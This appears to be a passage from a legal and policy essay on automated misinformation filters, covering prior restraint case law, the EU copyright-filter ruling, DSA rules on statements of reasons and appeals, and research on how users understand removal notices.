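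The European Court of Human Rights has declined to follow the American approach. In *Observer and Guardian v United Kingdom* (1991), it held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid prior restraints but that they call for "the most careful scrutiny". One reason was that even a short delay can destroy the value of news. The court later extended this reasoning to other publications on topical issues, which presumably include a resident's video of a breached levee.

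The court also considers how much innocent material a ban removes. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), it found a violation because the authorities had blocked all of Google Sites, a web hosting service, over one allegedly unlawful page.

### Llansó's argument that accuracy is not enough

Many people assume that these objections will fade as the software improves. Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, argues that they will not. With details that Vargas Penagos adds, the argument goes like this:

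1. A filter can find the few forbidden posts only by examining all of them, so everybody's speech has to pass a check before publication.
2. The software decides without a hearing and before the post has had any effect.
3. If it blocks a post wrongly, the author has to contest the decision, and the public goes without the post in the meantime. A post that the software passes to a human reviewer also has to wait.
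4. A more accurate model does this to fewer people, but it still checks everyone in advance and still leaves the wronged author to seek a remedy.

Even if a filter wrongly blocked only one upload in a million, a platform that receives 35 billion uploads a quarter would block 35,000 acceptable posts each quarter.

If a filter never misapplied a rule, nobody who followed the rules would lose a post, and most of the third step would disappear. But the company would still inspect everything people tried to publish, which may itself discourage some of them from posting. Readers would also be less likely to notice a bad rule, such as one that suppresses true rumours.

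Llansó is right that accuracy cannot settle the matter, but it still matters a great deal. A filter that blocks 35,000 acceptable posts does far less damage than one that blocks 35 million, and the *Yıldırım* ruling suggests that judges would take the difference into account. As Vargas Penagos acknowledges, filters are also milder than licensing in that an acceptable post normally goes up at once. Filters more closely resemble an injunction that the author must persuade someone to lift.

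### Private filters and government bans

The best reply to Llansó is that a platform is not a state. TikTok cannot imprison anyone, and an author whose video it blocks can upload it to YouTube or send it to a newspaper. A platform also has some claim to choose what it carries, as an editor may decline a letter. In *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation*, a study for the European Parliament, Sartor and Loreggia (2020) accept that platforms may filter lawful material that is objectionable in a particular community. They see value in communities having different standards, but they would not allow capricious or arbitrary choices.

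In the United States, the First Amendment protects free speech from restriction by the government, not by private companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields a platform that in good faith restricts material it finds objectionable, "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected". A law ordering platforms to block false claims about vaccines before publication would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge, but a platform may block the same posts under its own rules.

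In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression that the First Amendment can protect. *Machine Manipulation*, an article in Colorado's law review, argues that a platform deserves less of this protection when it delegates editorial decisions to AI, because it gives up control over them. This argument is more persuasive for a language model that reaches decisions by reasoning than for hash matching. But even with a language model, people at the company write the rules and set the threshold.

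European human rights law requires somewhat more of states: they must also protect free expression in relations between private parties. This duty does not give people a right to speak on any property they choose. In *Appleby v United Kingdom* (2003), a private shopping centre had barred campaigners from collecting signatures. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint, largely because they could campaign elsewhere.

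The strength of the reply therefore depends on where else the speaker can post. Someone with a theory about the moon landing loses little by moving to another site, but the resident at the levee needs to reach neighbours within the hour, and they may all be on the platform that blocked the video.

The reply is weakest when a government is behind the filter. CDT (2021), an American digital rights organisation, listed official pressure for automated filtering and officials' manipulation of companies' moderation among the trends that enable digital censorship. Heldt (2019) warns in *Upload-Filters* that codes of conduct may amount to "policy laundering", in which a government uses companies to obtain what it would struggle to enact openly.

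### Required, encouraged and chosen filters

Vargas Penagos considers whether a platform filters because the law requires it, because the law gives it an incentive, or by its own choice, since each case calls for a different justification. The table lists the main safeguards under this reading of European law.

| Reason for the filter | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A law or court order requires it | Blocking copies of a post that a court has found illegal | Precise limits on what the filter may block; periodic review of lasting orders; access to a court |
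| Liability or regulation encourages it | Blocking disinformation that a large platform has identified as a risk to elections | A clearly defined and pressing social need; technology reliable enough to minimise errors |
| The platform chooses it | Blocking spam, or misinformation that breaks only the platform's own rules | Proof that no milder measure would work; a narrow scope; usually a time limit |

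In every case, the user whose post is blocked also needs reasons and a prompt way to challenge the decision, which the DSA's rules on notices and appeals partly provide. Vargas Penagos would accept permanent filters against spam and child sexual abuse material, as long as the platform regularly reviewed their error rates. Filtering lawful content that merely breaks a platform's terms needs a stronger justification. These safeguards are partly extrapolated from cases about newspapers, court orders and blocked websites, and a court might well demand less of a private company.

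Liability can encourage platforms to filter posts even if no law mentions filters. Under EU law, a platform is generally not liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about the post, but then it has to act quickly. An EU regulation lets authorities order platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour. It explicitly makes automated tools optional, but Google, Meta and TikTok all report using them to comply.

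In *Delfi v Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a news portal's liability for leaving hateful comments online for six weeks, although the portal had a word filter and had received no prior notice about the comments. Two dissenting judges warned that such liability would push websites into constant monitoring, which they considered a blanket prior restraint. Less than a year later, in a Hungarian case, the same court held that expecting companies to foresee unlawful comments could require "excessive and impracticable forethought".

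Misinformation filters often fall between the last two rows of the table, because a company can write its own misinformation rule and call it voluntary, but adopt it mainly to satisfy a regulator. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess risks such as the spread of disinformation and to reduce those they find, if necessary by changing their own rules. The EU's 2022 code on disinformation commits its signatories to policies that limit harmful falsehoods, in language vague enough to allow filtering.

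### The copyright-filter ruling

Europe's most important ruling on upload filters, *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), concerns music and films. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to annul part or all of Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which makes large content-sharing platforms liable when users upload copyrighted works without permission. To escape liability, a platform must show it made best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that copyright holders had identified. It must also remove a work quickly after a complaint and try to stop anyone from uploading it again.

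Poland argued that no platform could do this without filtering every upload. It said the filters would block some lawful posts and delay others until they were no longer of interest. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replied that the directive did not limit free expression and that the legislature would not be responsible for any limit.

The CJEU agreed with Poland on both points. At the hearing, none of the directive's defenders could name a workable alternative to automatic filtering on large platforms, and the court concluded that Article 17 required such filtering in practice. It also concluded that this limited users' freedom of expression and that the EU legislature was responsible for the limit. It adopted the European Court of Human Rights' position that prior restraints are permissible only within "a particularly tight legal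 framework", and added that safeguards matter even more when the process is automated.

Poland lost anyway, because the CJEU found the framework tight enough. Its reasons were these:

- Platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringing works, but they must actually achieve the result that lawful uploads stay available.
- Users throughout the EU have a right to quote, criticise and parody copyrighted works.
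- A platform has to look for a work only after the copyright holder has supplied the necessary information about it.
- The law cannot make a platform block content if it would have to carry out its own independent assessment to find it unlawful.
- Users can complain, have a person review the decision, and go to an outside body or a court.
- The European Commission must consult users' organisations and others, and issue guidance.

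Poland proposed keeping only the duties to seek licences and to respond to complaints. The CJEU agreed that this would restrict speech less but held that it would also protect copyright less effectively.

The first reason matters most for other filters. The CJEU held, repeating a 2012 decision, that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" is incompatible with freedom of expression. Recognising a song is not enough to establish that an upload is unlawful, because the same recording may be lawful in a parody, or in some countries but not others. Vargas Penagos gives an example from 2021, when a police officer in Oakland, California, played a Taylor Swift song while activists were filming, and told them that the video could not go on YouTube. A filter that detected only the song would block a recording of an official at work.

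The ruling leaves it somewhat unclear how a platform can protect parody without independently assessing content. One answer, recommended in the Commission's guidance, is to automatically block only obvious infringements. Verfassungsblog's *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (2022) noted soon after the ruling that it could affect content moderation outside copyright.

### Could a misinformation filter pass the same test?

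A law requiring platforms to block misinformation in general would very probably fail a legal challenge, because most false statements are lawful. People may wrongly say that a vaccine does not work or that a politician lost an election, unless the statement also amounts to something like fraud or defamation. Even a filter that detected falsehood perfectly would therefore block mostly lawful posts, so better accuracy would not solve the problem. Llansó makes a similar point.

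A government could try to solve this by making the false statements illegal, but it would need to justify the ban, and the filter would still have to determine what was true. A copyright holder can give a platform a recording to match against new uploads. For misinformation, the nearest equivalent is a database of fact-checked claims, which is little help with corrections and new claims. Judging these closely resembles the independent assessment that the CJEU said platforms cannot be required to make.

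Error rates would be another obstacle. The CJEU set no maximum, but a court seems very unlikely to accept a filter that deletes more accurate posts than false ones, as the one in the earlier example did.

A much narrower law might survive. It could prohibit false information about when polls close and require platforms to block near-identical copies of any message that an election authority had identified as false, until the polls closed. Posts that quoted the message to correct it would have to stay up, and a person would have to review complaints within minutes. This would resemble the copyright system, with the election authority in the copyright holder's place.

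The test applies less directly to filters that platforms choose to use, because the case was about a duty imposed by legislation. Most moderation is based on platforms' own rules. Vargas Penagos cites a study of 131 million restrictions in the EU's database, in which platforms based 99.8% on their own terms and 0.2% on illegality. When platforms enforce their terms, the DSA requires them to act diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Scholars disagree about whether this lets users enforce freedom of expression directly against a platform.

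If courts review such filters closely, a short list of specific false claims about voting would be much easier to defend than a rule against "misleading" posts. The platform could show which claims the filter was designed to block, and a judge could check whether the blocked posts made those claims.

### The ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the DSA bars EU states from imposing a general obligation on platforms to monitor what users post or to search actively for illegal activity. The rule dates from a 2000 directive. EFF objects to general monitoring on both free expression and privacy grounds. A company that reviews every post collects a lot of information that governments may later want. EFF considers monitoring equally harmful when no law requires it but platforms would face too much legal risk without it.

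The CJEU relied on the ban in two cases brought by SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for musicians and other authors. In 2011 and 2012 it held that courts could not make an internet provider or a social network filter everything, for all users, at its own expense and for an unlimited time.

The ban on general monitoring has since become less strict. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the CJEU allowed national courts to order a platform to remove posts identical or equivalent in meaning to one already found illegal, whoever had written them. The order must describe the illegal content precisely enough that the platform does not have to make its own legal judgement. But software can find equivalent posts only by scanning every user's posts. Vargas Penagos explains that monitoring now counts as specific if it searches for specific content, even when it covers every post.

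Sartor and Loreggia concluded in 2020 that it was unclear which monitoring duties EU law prohibits. The preamble to the Digital Services Act now rules out general monitoring obligations imposed in practice as well as in law, which may lead judges to read the ban more broadly again.

Whatever its exact scope, the ban in Article 8 restricts governments. It does not stop TikTok from screening every upload on its own initiative, and under the DSA, platforms do not lose their protection from liability merely because they look for illegal content diligently and in good faith. While the EU was drafting the DSA, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed prohibiting most upload filters, with exceptions for bots and for content that a court or qualified staff had already classified as manifestly illegal. The final law left out this proposal. Article 8 therefore does not help authors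 when a platform's own filter blocks their accurate posts.

### National laws and who decides what is false

Governments have been passing misinformation laws at an increasing rate. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) lists 409 laws, proposals, codes and policy documents from 1995 to 2025. New entries rose from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025. By the end of 2025, the list included 271 binding measures, some no longer in force, and 151 of the 201 countries and other entities surveyed had adopted at least one. The survey excludes state and provincial laws and relies mostly on searches in English, so the true number is probably higher.

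The researchers sort these measures into six models:

- Truth-policing laws target false information as such.
- Criminal laws target particular harms.
- Platform laws regulate companies' systems.
- Victim-centred laws give rights and remedies to the people harmed.
- Provenance laws concern where content came from, including whether AI made it.
- Resilience policies try to make the public harder to mislead, for example through education.

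Laws that police truth and criminal laws are still among the most common measures, but since 2023 new measures have focused more on platforms, victims and the provenance of content, and on narrower subjects such as deepfakes. The share of new measures that mention elections rose from 9% in 2020–2022 to 31% in 2023–2025. Narrower laws are easier to reconcile with the European case law, but putting more responsibility on platforms gives them more reason to filter.

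Some attempts have failed. Australia's government withdrew a misinformation bill in November 2024, and Nepal withdrew a social media bill in February 2026. Abbas and colleagues also report that courts in India and Mongolia struck down measures for determining what was true. They list 34 measures that governments repealed or replaced, or that courts struck down. But 16 of these were temporary pandemic health rules, so the list is poor evidence that governments are generally abandoning such measures.

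Countries differ in who decides what is false. In Singapore, a government minister can order a correction or removal, and the recipient can later appeal to a court. India's rules would have let a government unit identify false statements about the government's own business, and platforms that left them up would have risked losing their legal protection. A French law of 2018 gives a judge 48 hours to rule on false claims that threaten an election. Under the DSA, decisions about lawful falsehoods fall mostly to the platform and the fact-checkers or authorities it chooses to rely on.

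Ministers have an interest in whether claims about them are judged true. Judges are more independent, but even a ruling within 48 hours would come too late for a rumour on polling day, and no court could examine every upload. A filter could apply a judge's ruling to later copies of the same claim. For a new claim, there would be no ruling, and the software would make the first decision about whether it was true.

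## What users are told, and what they understand

When a filter acts on a post, the author may learn a great deal about the decision or nothing at all. For example, at 6 a.m. a filter might block the resident's video of water coming over the levee.

| What the resident sees | What the resident can work out |
|---|---|
| The video on their own profile, as if it were public | Nothing, unless they ask someone else to look for it |
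| "Upload failed" | Something went wrong, perhaps the connection |
| "This video breaks our rules on misinformation" | The platform doubts something in the video, but not what |
| The claim in doubt, the evidence the software found and the rule it applied | Whether the platform has made a mistake |

Platforms can also warn people before they publish, as Meta does when its software detects a possible violation, so that the user can edit the post first. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, had recommended a similar notice. According to the Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, more than 100 million items triggered these warnings in 12 weeks of 2023. That total covers warnings under many of Meta's rules and doesn't measure how many people changed their posts.

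### Silent restrictions

On Reddit, volunteers and the bots they configure do most of the moderating, and the site doesn't automatically tell authors when a moderator removes a post. The author still sees the post on their own profile page. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users within hours of such a removal. Almost 42% had not noticed the removal until the researchers wrote to them.

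Reduced reach is even harder to notice. In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) writes that many platforms now use it for misleading and other risky content that comes close to breaking a rule.

Users who investigate may still reach the wrong conclusion. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, West and colleagues, 2019) describes a Twitter user with an organic farm shop who suspected the company of hiding their political tweets. The user viewed their own account through Tor, a browser that can make users appear to be in another country, and saw tweets that were missing from their normal view. They took this as censorship for political or commercial reasons. The researchers could not verify the story but thought that, if true, Twitter had most likely withheld the tweets in certain countries.

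People call this kind of secret restriction shadowbanning. Many users who believed it had happened to them felt frustrated and thought worse of the platforms, according to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*. Some of them were probably mistaken, so platforms that secretly restrict posts also get blamed for restrictions they never imposed.

### What Article 17 requires

In the EU, a platform generally may not restrict a post in secret. Article 17 of the DSA, in the final text from the Council of the European Union (2022), requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. The duty covers demotion as well as removal, and the law's preamble mentions shadowbanning by name. The platform owes the statement by the date the restriction begins, and it must include at least:

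- what the platform has done to the post and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative;
- any use of automated means in taking the decision, including whether software found the post;
- for a post it considers illegal, the law it relied on and why the post breaks that law;
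- for a post it considers to be against its terms, the term it relied on and why the post breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision, whether through an internal appeal to the platform, a court or an out-of-court dispute body, which is a certified independent organisation whose decisions do not bind the platform.

The information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and reasonably allow the user to make effective use of those remedies. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the law sets no benchmark for "specific", which leaves the amount of detail largely to the platforms. In a complaint against Facebook, the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) argued for a stricter reading, under which the "facts and circumstances" must identify the restricted content and let the user understand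 the main factual basis for the decision.

Article 17 doesn't mention blocked uploads, but its wording, "any restrictions of the visibility" of a user's content, seems broad enough to include a post that never became visible. A platform might reply that it never hosted the post. It is less clear whether the duty covers a post held for review, since it applies when the platform acts because it considers a post illegal or against its terms, and a platform holding the levee video has not decided that yet. If holds fall outside the duty, the platform could hold the video for the three hours that matter most without having to tell the resident.

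Users have at least six months to lodge an internal appeal, starting on the day the platform informs them of its decision. An author therefore doesn't run out of time because the platform kept silent, but this helps only authors who eventually find out about the decision.

### What platforms write in practice

On 16 November 2026, the EU's public database listed more than 4.7 billion statements of reasons, without personal data. These entries are the best public evidence of the reasons platforms give. They differ from the notices users receive, partly because the database has no field for how to challenge a decision.

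In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) assessed whether one entry from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and national marketplaces, contained answers to ten questions about the decision. A language model coded the entries and Brandes checked the coding. The table shows five of the questions, slightly reworded.

| Question | Answered in full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
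| Who or what decided? | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| What is the restriction, and where and for how long does it apply? | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Which rule did the platform apply, and how? | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| What must stay true for the restriction to hold? | 1 | 0 | 24 |

Of the 25 entries, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. Most of the 18 restated the category, described the process or named no rule. The only entry that explained the violation on both readings was about a browser extension that requested two named permissions it didn't use. Another platform typed "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts it relied on.

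The sample is small, nearly all of it is from a single day, and much of it has nothing to do with misinformation. But two of the gaps matter especially for misinformation filters. The database has no field for recording doubt about a claim, so a platform that removed an unconfirmed rumour can submit the same entry as one that removed a claim officials had already disproved. Only one entry contained any hint of uncertainty, describing a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content. The database also has no field for what would reverse the decision, which is often the most useful thing to know when a claim is unconfirmed.

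The official categories add to the vagueness. Platforms must assign each decision to one of 17 high-level categories, none of which is specifically for misinformation. A false polling time would fit "negative effects on civic discourse or elections", but it is less obvious where a false cure belongs. Ranucci and colleagues note that a platform can also choose a catch-all category for other violations of its terms. Because any content the terms forbid is a violation of them, a specific category and the catch-all can both describe the same decision accurately, and platforms have no rule for choosing between them.

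Ranucci and colleagues also summarise earlier research on the database. In one study, nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category. Other studies found that platforms seldom used the optional fields and that much of the free text was formulaic.

Platforms' database entries do not always match what they report elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes a platform that indicated some automation in its transparency reports but recorded no automated actions in the database. If the platform made the same error in its notices, users would have wrongly believed that a person had judged their posts.

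Platforms can improve their notices when they make it a priority. Turner (2026) writes in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta followed the Board's guidance and made its notices more specific when it removes content that a government has reported as illegal. Over a year, the share of users it notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Because these removals follow government requests, the figures are weak evidence about notices from automated filters.

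### How users explain removals to themselves

People who get no useful reason for a moderation decision tend to come up with their own. Researchers call these explanations folk theories, meaning informal ideas about how a system works that people develop from experience. West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, studied such theories by surveying 519 people whose content or accounts platforms had moderated. West found that moderation had significant effects well beyond freedom of expression, including on how users felt about the platforms, and proposed that platforms use moderation to educate people rather than punish them.

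Suzor and colleagues analysed 380 reports that users sent to Onlinecensorship.org, an advocacy website, between November 2015 and August 2017. Most concerned Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. In 108 reports, users were unsure which content had triggered the action, and only 190 users were confident they understood what the platform had done. The participants chose to report their cases and were probably angrier than the average moderated user, so the proportions may not hold for all moderated users.

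One of these cases involved an accusation of misinformation. Facebook suspended an Australian user's page, which had many contributors, and told the owner only that a post contained "malicious or misleading content". The owner guessed that the post was about either authoritarianism in American politics or China's plans for a global power grid, and concluded that the suspension was "politically motivated censorship". The owner offered to delete the post, but Facebook would not identify it.

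Suzor and colleagues also found users wondering whether an acquaintance, a government agency or an algorithm had reported them. The researchers saw no major technical obstacle to including a link to the post or an extract from it in every notice.

Some groups feel targeted more than others. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) surveyed 627 users in the United Kingdom and found that marginalised users often felt TikTok was censoring content that broke none of its rules. The survey recorded perceptions, so it cannot show how often these users were right. When a platform gives no specific reasons for its decisions, neither users nor outside researchers can tell which complaints are justified.

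### Whether explanations help

Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. They collected random posts less than 12 hours old, checked three hours later which ones had been removed, and invited the people who had written them. About 8% of those invited replied, mostly young men and mostly Americans. About 60% disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. In their written answers, 37% complained that they didn't understand why their posts had been removed.

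About 40% of the participants said they had received an explanation. They were more likely than the others to consider the removal fair (a standardised coefficient of 0.38, where 0 means no association) and slightly more likely to expect to post in the community again (0.09). Participants whose explanation told them something new also tended to see the removal as fairer. It made no significant difference whether they thought a person or a bot had written the explanation. The researchers suggest this is because human moderators often paste in prewritten text too.

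People also tended to see removals as fairer when the rules were clear, but reading the rules may not have helped. According to the paper's abstract, people who read the rules were more likely to see the removal as fair, but the detailed results show the opposite. The detailed results are plausible, because several participants complained of losing posts even though they had followed the rules carefully.

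Jhaver and colleagues measured associations, so they could not establish that explanations caused any of this. Communities that explain removals may also be better run in other ways. They also did not check whether the removals were correct, which matters a great deal for a filter that makes mistakes. If a removal was wrongful, a good explanation ought to make the post's author less willing to accept it and better able to dispute it. A platform that judged its notices by how fair users found them could favor notices that discourage justified complaints.

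The same research group then studied users' behaviour instead of their attitudes, analysing 32 million Reddit posts. The forum discussion *Transparency in moderation really matters* quotes the study's abstract. Explaining a removal reduced the odds that moderators would remove the user's later posts, and explanations written by people had no significant advantage over those from bots. Users may have learned the rules, or they may have learned to avoid risky subjects, which would be a loss if their original post was accurate.

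People also seem to learn from explanations addressed to others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. It found that users who had seen a removal explanation in June 2022 went on to post and interact more than similar users who had not. Pre-publication filters don't provide this benefit, because only the author can see their explanations.

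*Who, Why, and How* (2026) studies how the source, context and wording of the message relate to what users do after a removal. But there is little evidence on AI filters in particular. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic content that Facebook had censored, notes that not much is known about how well users understand and accept algorithmic moderation decisions. Reddit's volunteer moderators also enforce many rules about matters like format and relevance. An author can easily see that a title lacks a question mark, but someone whom a platform accuses of spreading a falsehood may have good grounds to disagree.

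### Why a score is not a reason

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.94 to the election volunteer's post correcting the rumour about polls closing at 5 p.m. The platform could include that score in its notice, but the volunteer would learn only that the classifier's confidence was high. A post can score 0.94 because it repeats a known rumour, because it resembles posts that do, or because its style was rare in the training data. The volunteer would need a different reply in each case.

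With a simple classifier, the platform could also list the words that raised the score. That would accurately describe how the software reached its result, but it might still be a bad reason for blocking a post. The classifier that Verma examined had learned to treat "said" and the names of weekdays as signs of reliable news. A platform using such a filter might have to tell the volunteer that the post looked false partly because it didn't name a weekday.

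Brandes draws on earlier research to distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. Article 17 requires some of both, since the platform has to disclose its use of automated means and explain why the post breaks the rule. A score alone doesn't explain or justify a decision very well.

### Explanations written by a language model

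A language model can turn a bare decision into a fluent paragraph, and the Oversight Board thinks such tools may become better at explaining enforcement to users. The danger is that the paragraph will describe something other than what caused the decision. This can happen easily when one system decides and another explains:

1. The classifier gives a post a score of 0.94 and the platform blocks it.
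2. The platform sends a language model the post and the name of the rule, and asks it to tell the author what was wrong.
3. The model looks for something in the post that could break the rule, and writes that the post gives a false closing time for the polls.

The author will find this explanation believable, and it may be true, but the model would probably have written much the same if the capital letters had triggered the classifier. One way to check is to remove the sentence about closing times and score the post again. If the score is still above the threshold, the block did not depend on the reason in the notice.

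Using the same language model to judge a post and explain the verdict makes the explanation more likely to reflect the real reason for the verdict, but does not guarantee it. The model writes its explanation by predicting plausible text, which may not match the computation that produced the verdict. This is a particular concern if the platform asks for the explanation only after the verdict.

American administrative law has a rule against a similar practice by government agencies. As Brandes explains, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that courts should judge an agency on "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones, partly so that people challenging a decision don't have to keep answering new reasons. The rule doesn't bind platforms, but their users can face the same difficulty, as Meta's changing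 explanations during the 2026 election campaigns showed.

Nobody can detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it alone. Brandes showed this by taking an invented record of a divided decision and changing the dissenting vote to agreement, so that the decision appeared unanimous. The false version passed all four automatic checks Brandes had designed. Only a comparison with a separate log of the votes would have revealed the change.

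When it decides on a post, a platform should save the matched claim, the evidence, the rule and the time. A language model can then write the notice in plain words, in the author's own language if necessary, giving only the recorded reason. The platform can check the notice against the record.

### What a misinformation notice needs

A notice about nudity may only need to show the author the image and the rule. A misinformation notice has to explain a disagreement about facts, so it also needs to include the disputed claim, the evidence against it, and what would change the decision.

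A post can contain several claims, so the notice has to identify the one the platform doubts. It also has to give the source and date of the platform's evidence. If TikTok told the resident at the levee that yesterday's county statement reported all levees holding, the resident would see immediately that the statement was out of date. Depending on the case, the platform might change its decision if the author supplied a newer official statement or the original of a cropped photograph, or edited the post to make clear that it quotes a rumour in order to deny it.

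The volunteer's post read, "People are sharing a message that polls close at 5 p.m. today. That's wrong. Polls close at 8." Here is a poor notice for that post.

> We couldn't publish your post because it goes against our Community Standards on misinformation. Repeated violations may lead to restrictions on your account.

The volunteer knows that the post is accurate but has no idea what the platform objected to. They might suspect the closing time of 8 p.m., check it again and find nothing wrong. They might also conclude that the platform doesn't allow posts about voting, and give up. An adequate notice for the same post could read:

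> We blocked your post at 11.42 today. Nobody else can see it in any country, and the block has no end date. Your post says "polls close at 5 p.m. today", but the election authority's website gave the closing time as 8 p.m. when we checked at 11.40. Our rule on voting information forbids false voting hours. Software found and blocked the post after matching your sentence with a false message that is going around today, and no person has looked at it. The match does not show whether you were repeating that message or correcting it. We will publish the post if you were correcting the message, or if the authority has changed the hours. You can edit the post now or ask a person to review it. You can also go to an out-of-court dispute body or a court.

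The volunteer can now see within seconds that the software mistook a quotation for a claim. They can fix the problem by making the correction more explicit, although authors shouldn't have to rewrite accurate posts. The notice covers every point in Article 17 that applies to a post like this, and a platform could send most of it to users outside the EU as well.

A matching system already has almost all the specific information in the notice, such as the matched claim, its verdict and the source. A classifier that produces only a score cannot supply the disputed claim or the evidence. If the platform cannot fill in those parts, it probably doesn't know enough about the post to block it, and a prompt asking the author to check the facts would be better.

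Brandes makes a related point with another invented record, in which a system applied a rule to a case the rule did not cover. Because the record was complete and truthful, a reader could apply the rule to the listed evidence and discover that the result was wrong. Good notices likewise make it possible to discover wrongful removals. They let the affected user, who has the strongest motive, check the decision, although they don't make the filter more accurate.

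### Whether detailed reasons help people evade the rules

The usual argument for vague notices is that specific ones help people get around the filter. A spammer who knows what triggered a block can change it and try again. Suzor and colleagues explain that some platforms shadowban spammers so that the spammers don't realise they need a new account.

EU law accepts this argument for spam. Article 17 does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as advertising spread through bots or fake accounts. A network of fake accounts that spreads false polling times for political reasons isn't commercial, so on the plain wording its operators would be entitled to reasons for each post the platform blocks, as long as the platform has their contact details.

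Vague notices don't prevent evasion. Users already write "c0vid" to get past filters, and the Oversight Board cites anti-vaccine groups on Facebook that called themselves "dinner parties". Anyone with two accounts can post several versions of a claim from one and check from the other which ones get through. Vague notices work best against careless offenders, and they leave honest users, who don't run such tests, without an explanation.

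A notice can also be specific about the claim without revealing how the software found it. Someone deliberately spreading the false closing time learns very little from being told that polls close at 8. They would learn much more from the threshold, the list of words that raised the score, or the number of posts per hour that triggers a check. The volunteer doesn't need any of those details to show that the block was a mistake.

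The adequate notice above still carries some risk, because it shows which sentence the software matched. A determined liar could reword that sentence or pretend to be correcting it. Part of the fall in later removals on Reddit might come from a few people who had learned to evade the rules rather than follow them. But the liar could have guessed which sentence caused the block without the notice, since it was the false one. The volunteer was much less likely to guess, because nothing in the post was false.

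## Appealing to the platform

An author who learns that a filter has blocked a post can usually ask the platform to reconsider. The company that blocked the post also decides this internal appeal, but the appeal is still the only formal remedy likely to be quick enough for a post about today's polling hours.

### What Article 20 requires

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to have a complaints system. Users can contest the removal or demotion of a post, the suspension of an account, or a decision that stops them earning money from their content. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Both groups can complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*.

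The article also regulates how the platform handles a complaint:

- The system must be easy to use and must help people submit precise, well-supported complaints.
- The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, without discrimination.
- If a complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.
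- The platform must give reasons for its answer and mention out-of-court dispute bodies and other remedies.
- It must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

The last rule clearly forbids a system in which software rejects complaints without any employee involved, but a platform could argue that staff "supervise" the decisions if they check a sample each week. The law's preamble suggests a stricter reading, since it calls for human review where platforms use automated means.

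"Timely" does not set a specific deadline either. A platform that answers an appeal after four days may well have complied, even if the post was about an election held on the first day.

Posts held for review may fall outside Article 20 for the same reason that they may fall outside the duty to give reasons. The resident at the levee might then have no decision to appeal until the platform blocked the post.

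Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, partly agrees with scholars who want stronger procedures for severe measures, such as closing an account, and lighter ones for labels. Urgency should also count, because blocking a single flood warning for three hours can do more harm than suspending a bicycle repair channel for a week.

### From the complaint to the decision

TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in moderation, describes how companies usually organise appeals. An appeal typically starts from a link in the notice, and the link identifies the post and rule concerned. An author who never received a notice has no such link and may have to find a contact form.

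Platforms differ in what they let the author submit. Some accept a single click, while others provide a text field or make users read the rules first. Companies use such hurdles partly to discourage hopeless appeals, but free text also brings problems such as lies and abuse directed at staff. A click may be enough for a dispute about nudity, because the reviewer can look at the picture again. It works poorly for misinformation, where the author often knows something the platform doesn't. The volunteer needs one sentence to explain that the post corrects the rumour, and the resident needs to attach a second video that shows where the first was filmed.

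Some appeals never reach a reviewer. TSPA mentions automatic rejection of appeals that are too old or that a more severe penalty has made irrelevant. The rest usually go through much the same tools and systems as the original decision. This is sensible because a company that applied different standards to appeals could restore and remove the same post repeatedly. But a reviewer who sees only what the first reviewer saw is likely to make the same mistake. For example, if the volunteer's appeal arrives as the extracted claim "polls close at 5 p.m." next to the verdict "false", a careful reviewer will reject it.

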